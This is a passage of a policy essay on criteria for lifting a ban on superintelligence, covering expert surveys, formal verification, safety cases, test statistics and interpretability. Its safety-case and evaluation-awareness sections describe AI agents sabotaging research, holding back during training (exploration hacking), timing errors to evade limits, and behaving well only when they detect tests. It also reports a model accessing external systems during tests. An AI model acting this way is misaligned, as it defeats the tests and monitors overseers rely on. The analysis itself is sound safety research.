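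His historical record is hard to check, because nobody polled the scientists of earlier centuries. The standard also suits established facts better than predictions. A careful scientist would hesitate to call it a fact that an unbuilt system will be safe, so on a strict reading the Statement's condition could never reach 95 per cent agreement. A narrower claim might reach it, such as the claim that a given method has kept every system of a certain kind open to correction. The assessor would still have to decide whether that result applies to superintelligence.

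### Where expert opinion stands

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main results. Researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of three versions of the question, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

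They were just as divided about the pace of development. When asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The higher figure is the relevant one here, because lifting a ban would permit systems of that kind.

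Smaller polls show wide disagreement between individual experts. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 per cent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some thought that too little was known to make an estimate. The 25 leading researchers from companies and universities interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were split over whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey on why AI experts disagree about existential risk.

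There is no consensus on whether superintelligence will be safe or catastrophic. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, proposes asking American and Chinese experts which methods would best address each risk. He predicts that their answers will also be contradictory, with "no clear majority". He thinks beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent. They may, but scientists can agree that a danger is real and still disagree about how to remove it.

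### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research to take a survey. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. Publishing at these venues shows skill in AI research, but not necessarily any knowledge of alignment. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, one of those companies, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026), but his estimate doesn't show what his colleagues think.

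Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and they may think differently from those who did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of its questions presupposed that AI threatens human existence (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Scientific American). If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates concern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be overrepresented, which would make the survey understate concern.

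Self-selection can greatly change a survey's result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience of an event at Harvard a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers in 2023.

FRI chooses its panellists and defines expertise more broadly. The 277 experts who answered its 2025 survey included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). This mixture suits the Statement, because an economist may know more than a computer scientist about whether competition will push developers to cut corners. The MIRI condition concerns only alignment methods, so the relevant experts are people who have developed such methods or tried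 to break them. That group is much smaller, and many of its members will have a stake in the answer.

### What the experts are asked

AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation could be automated. The researchers gave even odds of the first happening by 2042 and the second by 2098, 56 years later, although the two questions sound nearly equivalent.

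People also repeat results without the exact wording of the question. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft, cites the survey as showing a median chance of about 10 per cent that AI "kills us all", but the question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. FRI made a different mistake when it first reported on the panel. It had asked experts what share of their fellow panellists would later say that a given scenario had come true, and it reported the answers as the probability of that scenario. It corrected the report after a critic noticed the error, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

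Vickers also had trouble with wording. According to Coda Story, he tested his idea of polling scientists by asking colleagues an open-ended question about the colour of grass. Many answered, but they argued about whether colour is a property of objects or only of light, and the data were almost worthless.

The most important part of an exit criterion's wording is the level of risk. In the AI Impacts survey, 74 per cent of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 25 per cent. About three quarters might well say yes if asked whether humanity will avoid such an outcome, but more than half would have to say no if asked whether the risk is below 0.1 per cent, because they put it at 10 per cent or higher. The same beliefs could therefore look like broad agreement that AI is safe or like a majority against lifting the ban. A usable question has to state the maximum risk,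 the kind of system and the conditions under which someone would build it.

### What share must agree

Suppose an assessor asks 1,000 experts whether an alignment method is good enough to lift the ban, and 720 say yes, 60 say no and 220 are undecided. Agreement is 92 per cent among those with a view (720 of 780) but 72 per cent among all the experts. If lifting the ban requires three quarters to agree, the ban ends only if the undecided experts are excluded.

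Undecided experts should probably count against lifting the ban. An expert who believes too little is known, as some in the Nordic poll did, in effect believes that nobody has yet shown the method to be safe. Leaving these experts out of the count would make widespread doubt look like near-unanimity.

By Vickers's standard, the method fails under either way of counting. Even if all 220 undecided experts came to support it, agreement would reach only 94 per cent, so the 60 opponents could keep the ban in place by themselves. Whether they should be able to depends on their reasons. If they are the only people who have tried hard to break the method, and they succeeded, then 94 per cent agreement is worth very little. If they have no evidence and reject every method on principle, they resemble the scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS. The percentage is the same in both cases, so someone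 also has to examine the objections, whatever share the rule requires.

### The forecasting record of expert panels

Experts' forecasts of AI progress can be checked sooner than their forecasts of AI risk, so their accuracy on progress gives some idea of how far to trust them on risk. The record so far is not encouraging. In late 2025, most of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) experts did not expect AI to reach superintelligence by the end of the decade, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In 2026, FRI said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

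An error about progress can carry over into an estimate of risk. Suppose someone accepts FRI's median risk figures of 2 per cent for slow progress and 10 per cent for rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance. Their overall estimate is 3.6 per cent (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10). If rapid progress really has an 80 per cent chance, the estimate should be 8.4 per cent.

An assessor who received only the median would also not know how much the panellists differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that when panellists were asked in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematics problems) by 2040, a quarter of them gave it an 81 per cent chance and another quarter only 30 per cent.

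This suggests that an assessor shouldn't lift a ban based on a median estimate only slightly below the limit. It doesn't show that experts are wrong about risk in particular, or that anyone else would do better.

### Two tasks for an expert council

An alternative to surveying a whole field is to appoint a council. Finke considers two tasks that governments might give it.

The council could estimate the overall probability of catastrophe, such as human extinction within the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke's rule is presumably meant to end the agreement once it no longer reduces this probability by much. As printed, the rule would end the agreement if the agreement made catastrophe substantially *less* likely, which is probably an error.

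Finke worries that giving the council this task could make governments less willing to sign. Governments may weigh dangers differently from the council. One may care most about unemployment, for example, while the council concentrates on AI systems that escape control. Governments may also be more or less cautious than the council. If they expect its estimate to bind them anyway, they will see this as a loss of sovereignty.

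The rule could also lift the ban because the agreement had stopped working. Suppose covert projects spread until the risk is 19 per cent with the agreement and 20 per cent without it. The council would correctly report that the agreement makes little difference, and the rule would lift the ban while the danger was almost as great as ever. To avoid this, the council would have to report the risk itself as well as how much the agreement reduces it.

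Governments could instead give the council a list of specific problems and ask it to judge whether anyone has solved them. Finke compares this to the Millennium Prize Problems. One problem might be to build an AI system with mathematically provable guarantees, though he notes that many developers consider such systems out of reach. Another might be to build a capable model that never produces harmful output, even when well-paid testers try to elicit it.

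He describes a trial of that second kind. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from a system. Many succeeded in some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the system to the public as a challenge, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If the criterion had been that nobody could do this, the system would have passed with the hired testers and failed with the public.

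Mathematicians can agree that someone has solved a prize problem because they share a precise statement of it and a standard of proof, but alignment has neither yet. Finke doesn't recommend any of his examples because he thinks none would be enough alone. A council might declare every problem on the list solved and still miss a danger that nobody thought to include.

The list still seems the better task, because experts would assess matters they can investigate and governments would decide how much risk is acceptable. It also comes closer to Miller's conditions, since people who share a test have at least some common standard of evidence. The council should be free to report that the list has become inadequate, or its members could end up certifying a set of answers they no longer believe in.

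### Problems that allow only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that today's scientists could judge when to lift a ban. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they object that the scientific community relies too heavily on trial and error and on small steps. Scientists usually discover that a theory is wrong when an experiment fails, and then they try again. But the step from human intelligence to superintelligence has to succeed the first time, because a failure could leave nobody to try again.

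If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a better survey would not help. An alignment method might work on every system that researchers can safely test, then fail on the first superintelligence. More than 95 per cent of experts, from every background and relying on varied evidence, could then agree and still be wrong. Miller uses the term "epistemic misfortune" for cases where circumstances systematically mislead people who are reasoning as well as they can. Some forecasters on FRI's panel are optimistic because they expect smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI can kill a tenth of humanity, an assumption that Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

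Yudkowsky and Soares do not want the ban to last forever, and they don't think it could. Their preferred exit is to hold AI back for several decades while biotechnology makes some people much more intelligent. They imagine researchers so capable that they would never expect a project to finish on time and within budget unless it would, and would never accept a false theory just because everyone around them did. Those researchers would have a chance of getting superintelligence right on the first attempt.

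One reply is that engineers have done difficult things on the first attempt. Apollo 11 landed a crew on the Moon on the first try, after earlier missions had rehearsed almost every other stage. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the engineers already understood the relevant physics, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's goals change as it becomes more capable. The comparison with Apollo holds only if such a theory exists, or if weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones.

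The wait would also be long. If enhancement means genetic changes before birth, the first enhanced researchers would need about thirty years to grow up and train, on top of the time needed to develop the technology. At the loss of 0.5 per cent a year used earlier, a thirty-year delay would be as bad as a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts the present risk at 20 per cent would accept the delay only if enhanced researchers could bring the risk below 5 per cent and ordinary research could not do so sooner. For someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain with present methods, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, the delay is easily worthwhile. People therefore disagree about enhancement mostly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much ordinary research can achieve.

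Greater intelligence could also make the ban harder to keep. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people who study existing AI models to learn enough to build more efficient ones long before they learn enough to align them. Smarter researchers might reach that dangerous in-between stage sooner.

Everyone else would also have to decide whether to trust these enhanced people. A small group, perhaps with similar training, would do badly on Miller's diversity condition, and outsiders might be unable to follow their reasoning. Outsiders could still check their predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers whose forecasts rarely fail, among other qualities, and an assessor can apply that test to people alive today. Before each new experiment on a permitted system, alignment experts could record what they expect to happen, and the assessor could give more weight to those who are usually right. A poor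 record on these weaker systems would be a strong reason not to lift the ban on an expert's word, though a good record would not prove that the expert is right about superintelligence.

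## Verified alignment as a criterion

A ban's exit criterion could be the evidence that an alignment method works, rather than expert agreement, which presumably rests on that evidence. People who want this usually ask for "verified" alignment, by which they may mean a mathematical proof, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, or a long run of tests without a failure. A law that lifted the ban once alignment was "verified", without defining the term, would leave the assessor to choose between these very different standards.

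### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof that a sorting program is correct shows that it will sort every list, whereas testing it on a million lists shows only that it sorted those. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Bengio and Russell, proposes guarantees of this kind for AI systems.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure about. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the modelled world and produces a certificate that others can audit.

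For a self-driving car, the specification might contain traffic rules and a maximum probability of collision. The world model would describe the car, the road, the weather and how other road users behave. The verifier would try to prove that the driving software stays within the limit in every situation the model allows. Once the car is on the road, a monitor would watch for signs that the model is wrong and, if it found any, hand control to a simpler backup system.

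The guarantee need not be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. They think strong guarantees require at least level 8, where a tester who stops early knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined. Most current safety testing falls far below level 8.

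Any such guarantee depends on the world model. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A system that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will then be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε, the upper limit on the risk of failure at each step, is one in a million, the guaranteed chance of completing a million steps without failure is only 37 per cent. Guaranteeing a total risk below 0.1 per cent over the same number of steps would require an ε of about one in a billion.

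*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes chips that run software only if it carries a valid proof that running it satisfies a given specification. The same rule could govern drones, robots and DNA synthesisers. People would keep control of the specification, while AI would write most of the code and proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the final software to be a neural network, because they think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify. They hope to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which would require much better interpretability.

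The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't require anyone to trust the AI that writes the proofs. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, and no amount of intelligence lets a system prove something false. That would be useful for a ban agreed between rivals, because if an American laboratory claimed to have met the exit criterion, Chinese officials could run the checker themselves. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which several states ratified partly because each could verify what the others were doing. The two sides would still have to agree beforehand on the specification and the world model.

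### Whether anyone can write the specification

The main objection is that proofs apply to mathematical objects, while the danger is in the physical world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to guarantee that the landing software had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk, so even perfect software would have left most of the risk in place.

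Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a good enough simulation, someone would have to measure a real body in enough detail to start it.

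Human interests may be harder to specify than biology. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" has no sharp boundary and that proxy measures for it can fail. A measure that tracks harm in ordinary life may stop tracking it once a powerful system searches for ways to satisfy the measure. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't solve this, because even unlimited data about people's choices is usually consistent with several accounts of what they want.

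Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. If alignment is such a property, no universal alignment checker can exist. Proofs about particular programs are still possible. Engineers have proved important properties of seL4, the core of an operating system, though Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as gargantuan. In practice, developers would have to design a system for verification from the start, and an assessor could reject any system that came without a proof.

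Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the objection that the world is too complex. The model can include its own uncertainty. It also doesn't have to predict what people will do, since it can include a wide range of possible behaviour and the system can be required to be safe for all of it. This is sound, but a system that must be safe whatever anyone does may be allowed to do very little.

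They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must have one. This argument seems weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan. A model inside a neural network is also no use to a verifier until people can read it.

The best defence of formal verification is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that this moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to convince him that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers worked directly on the threats that worry them. He may well be right for a developer deciding what to do next, but an assessor who must justify a decision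 to suspicious governments has more use for a written list of assumptions, since each government can challenge the items it doubts.

A narrow specification avoids much of the dispute. A commenter on Dickson's essay complains that he attacks a proposal to prove arbitrary DNA harmless, when Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest much smaller targets, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Other examples are a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. Such proofs seem achievable. They would make a world with superintelligence somewhat safer, but they would not show that a superintelligence was aligned.

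Finke describes how a formal guarantee could become a condition for relaxing the ban. Developers would have to produce a class of provably safe systems that could deliver a significant part of the economic benefit expected from unrestricted AI. The proof would not have to cover every possible superintelligence, and it would justify permitting only that class of systems.

### Progress on formal guarantees in 2025 and 2026

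Dalrymple later directed the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The programme set out in 2024 to demonstrate useful AI under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". It has since changed direction twice.

In late 2025 ARIA stopped a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the latest general models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, and that he now thought they would soon gain many of the necessary abilities without his help. He decided to spend more on the mathematical tools that those models would use. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections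 between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

The political aim changed too. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, its revised plan of May 2026, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA has moved £18 million from training AI models to building the tools. These changes make it less likely that a gatekeeper will soon be ready to serve as an exit criterion, although the technical work continues until the end of 2027.

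Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and one technique she describes would help with systems that contain neural networks. To show that a network will keep a power grid stable, an AI searches for a mathematical function whose existence implies stability, rather than proving stability directly. The function is hard to find but comparatively easy to check. Dickson's argument that formal methods would already be common if they were practical is weaker if machines can do the work that made them impractical.

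But making proofs easier to write does not make the specification right. Ammann acknowledges that as proof-writing expands, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still understand and audit. Work on the world model is at an earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models of their environment that can be formally analyzed, and correct them as they go. It cites earlier results in which researchers could measure how far a learned model departs from its environment. Verification needs this kind of measurement, but the proposal is a research vision, not a working method for the open world.

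### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given setting. The method comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). It requires less than a proof, because the evidence can include experiments and expert judgement as well as mathematics. It is also narrower, because it must address a particular system that particular people will use in a particular way, not superintelligence in general.

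The writer begins with a main claim, such as "this system will not cause unacceptable harm here", and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. At every division, the writer explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. The writer also lists and answers defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the case.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) apply this method to alignment. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They imagine a somewhat superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by inventing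 results.

People may not be able to tell whether a superhuman system's answers are right, so the developer trains it through debate. One copy of the system gives an answer and breaks it into smaller claims. Another copy estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that imitates human judges settles a small part of the dispute, and the copies are rewarded based on its decision. The developer hopes that honest answers will earn the most reward, because a capable opponent will expose false ones.

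The safety case then needs four claims:

1. Training has worked, meaning that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays below a limit, ε, while the system is in use, because the company keeps training it.
4. In this setting, a system with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable harm.

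The last claim depends on how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a piece of research. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in each run and ε is 0.1 per cent, so that it makes ten errors per run on average. If effective sabotage needs 100 bad actions and errors occur at random, sabotage will practically never happen. But a scheming agent would choose when to err. It could behave perfectly in nine runs, take 100 bad actions in the tenth, and still average ten per run. Buhl and colleagues therefore need the error limit to hold within each run and the resets to stop the agent from coordinating across runs.

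The weakest premise supports the first claim. Training can reinforce a strategy only if the system tries it, so a system might deliberately avoid certain strong arguments to keep training from rewarding them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. Training would still appear to the developer to have finished successfully. The case therefore needs evidence that the system has not held back, but Buhl and colleagues write that they do not know how to get robust evidence of this, which they call "a major gap".

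To check whether a debater is holding back, a developer could freeze it and train the other debater specifically to beat it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably playing as well as it could. Proponents of this test expect that a full solution will also require new ways to examine a model's internals.

Other parts of the case also have little evidence behind them. It describes the belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle as "mostly a hunch" and leaves the space for evidence blank. It leaves another blank beside the claim that small errors in the debaters' probabilities will not change the final answer. In experiments, debate has helped judges reach the truth when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. It has not reliably helped when debaters and judges had the same information, which is closer to the situation that matters.

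Buhl and colleagues admit all this, and conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. An advantage of the format is that a reader who distrusts the conclusion can see where evidence is missing and what evidence would be needed. An assessor could refuse to lift a ban while any essential claim lacked evidence, which is a clearer rule than asking whether alignment is "solved".

Even a completed version of the case would not justify building superintelligence, because it assumes that the system is not extremely superhuman and that a few errors would do little damage. Buhl and colleagues think the second assumption probably fails for the most dangerous systems. If it fails, continued training does not help, because the first serious error might come before anyone could correct it. They suggest that the case might cover an early system that does alignment research under careful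 conditions. It could therefore support a limited relaxation of the ban.

For this case alone to support a limit of 0.1 per cent on the risk of catastrophe, the combined doubt about its four claims would also have to be no more than 0.1 per cent, or an average of 0.025 per cent each. Nobody could justify that much confidence in a premise that rests on a hunch. Several independent safety cases for the same system might come closer to supporting that limit, and Buhl and colleagues recommend combining their argument with others.

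In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. This is earlier than usual, since most safety cases concern finished systems proposed for deployment. Because the final model could not yet be tested, the case would have to rely on earlier models, theory about what the training will produce, and containment strong enough to hold the model if the theory is wrong. OpenAI had practical reasons to look at this stage. It wrote in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that an incident involving the company Hugging Face had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards throughout training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests.

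Such a requirement resembles a small conditional ban, with each training run on hold until its developer has made a safety case for it. It would give regulators practice judging safety cases for systems much weaker than superintelligence.

### What a clean test record proves

Most evidence about current models comes from behavioural tests, in which testers put a model in many situations and count how often it does something it shouldn't. Simple statistics limit what testers can conclude from a perfect score.

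Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and the tests are independent of each other. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

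p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. But a car that fails on average once every million miles would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the test shows only that the failure rate is below three in a million miles.

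The required failure rate depends on how often people will use the system. A system that fails once in a million actions on average has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once over a million actions. If one failure could be catastrophic, and the total risk over a million actions must stay below 0.1 per cent, the failure rate per action has to be about one in a billion. To show this, testers would need 3 billion trials without a failure. That might be possible for short questions that a computer can mark. If each trial is a research project lasting a day, even 3 million trials would take 3,000 copies of the system almost three years.

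These figures assume that the trials are independent. Testers who write 30 scenarios and reword each 100 times have 3,000 trials, but if the wording makes no difference, they learn only as much as they would from 30. The rule of three then gives a bound of 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

They also assume that the tests represent real use, which is harder to achieve. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, ChatGPT underwent months of evaluation before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. Some users were trying to make it fail and tried things that the evaluators had not.

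OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on long tasks. When staff began to use it internally, it failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI attributes this partly to the model's persistence, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The earlier test results may have been accurate for short tasks, but they gave no bound on failures in long ones.

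### Evaluation awareness

Better sampling can fix an unrepresentative test if the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. This may not hold for a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass every test and still fail often in real use.

Recognising a test is not itself misconduct. A well-aligned model might recognise one and still act as it would anywhere else, but its test record would look the same as that of a model that behaves well only when it knows it is being tested.

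OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one training run. The International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

A small extension of the rule of three gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining n(1 − r) tests are informative, and the bound becomes

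p ≈ 3/[n(1 − r)]

If r is 20.6 per cent, 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.126 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and testers can restore the 0.1 per cent bound by running about 26 per cent more tests. If r is 99 per cent, only 30 of the 3,000 tests are informative and the bound is 10 per cent.

The rate that Apollo and OpenAI measured would be only a nuisance if the model were equally likely to recognise every test, as this simple account assumes. But it may be much more likely to recognise the important tests, because testers cannot safely give it a real chance to seize control of something vital. They have to invent one, and an invented opportunity may look too convenient. A model could then miss most routine tests and recognise nearly every test of catastrophic behaviour. The average recognition rate would look reassuring, but the tests that bear on lifting the ban would provide almost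 no information.

More tests of the same kind would not help. Testers can make scenarios more realistic or build them from records of actual use. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests it seems to recognise as tests with its behaviour in others. If it behaves the same in both, that is some evidence that awareness of being tested makes no difference, but the comparison depends on knowing which tests the model recognised.

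The model's written reasoning is one source of that knowledge. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and people or other AI systems can check these steps for signs of deception or evaluation awareness. This catches problems that a harmless-looking final answer would hide. It works only if the text is legible and reflects what drives the model's behaviour. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so written reasoning can lead evaluators to undercount how often this happens.

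OpenAI has said that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, became harder to monitor. If that continues, test results will become less informative even when the scores stay the same. If a later model never mentions being tested, the tests may be realistic enough that the model doesn't detect them, or the model may detect them without writing that down. Testers can't tell which is true if they can no longer follow the model's reasoning.

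Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testing relies on test inputs resembling those in real use, so it is hard to rule out that a system is detecting evaluations and subverting them. If interpretability becomes good enough, testers might use evidence from inside the model to learn what its written reasoning leaves out.

### What an assessor could accept

Proofs are most useful where people can say exactly what must not happen. For example, an assessor could accept a proof that software in an offline data centre cannot send messages out, if inspectors also confirmed that the hardware matched its description. The debate-based safety case needs that kind of containment. Nobody today could prove that a superintelligence's advice serves human interests, because nobody can specify exactly what that means.

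Tests could supply other parts of the same safety case, such as estimates of the accuracy of human judges or the rate of ordinary mistakes. Test results can justify keeping a ban more easily than lifting it, because one serious, reproducible failure refutes a claim that a system is safe, but a system that passes millions of tests may have recognised that it was being tested.

A completed safety case could give an assessor good grounds to permit one system in one setting, but it would not establish that a method aligns superintelligence in general, which is what the MIRI draft's consensus condition concerns. If a ban is to end on verified alignment, its text should therefore require the developer to name the system, the setting and the maximum risk, and to list the assumptions the case depends on. The text should also end the permission if any of those assumptions turns out to be false.

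## Mature interpretability as a criterion

Interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally, might expose a model that behaves well only in tests it recognises. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, since the answers may be useful but are unreliable.

A ban could stay in place until interpretability is mature, but "mature" has no agreed meaning. Amodei thought it was too early to legally require companies to inspect their models' internals, because it was unclear what such a law should specify. Anyone writing an exit criterion would have to decide what to require.

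### Features, circuits and sparse dictionaries

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, which are held in units called neurons. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons contribute to many concepts, an arrangement called superposition. A feature is a pattern across many neurons that corresponds to a single concept.

Researchers search for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of patterns. It approximates each activation h as a weighted sum of dictionary entries:

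h ≈ ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is an entry and each a is the strength with which it is present. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₘ|)

The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The second pushes most of the strengths to zero, so a person only has to look at a few entries at a time. Raising λ gives shorter explanations but larger errors. The dictionary does not explain the remainder, h − ĥ.

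Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and used another AI system to label them. Researchers can check a label by amplifying the feature. When they amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A circuit is a group of features that act on one another. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". An auditor looking for a hidden goal needs to examine circuits as well as features, since a "deception" feature might be active only because the input is a spy novel. By 2025 researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

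### Whether features account for the outputs

Finke suggests one possible test of maturity, which requires that an exhaustive set of intelligible features can explain the outputs of at least one model above a given level of capability. He notes that nobody has agreed on a precise version.

Counting identified features is a poor test of mature interpretability, because nobody knows how many a model contains and so nobody could tell when the list was complete. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million identified features would cover at most 3 per cent of them.

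Another measure is the share of the variation in a model's activations that a method captures, but a result from July 2026 shows why this can mislead. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates the average effect, over a thousand texts, of a small change in an activation on the words a model produces now or later. For any activation, it gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say.

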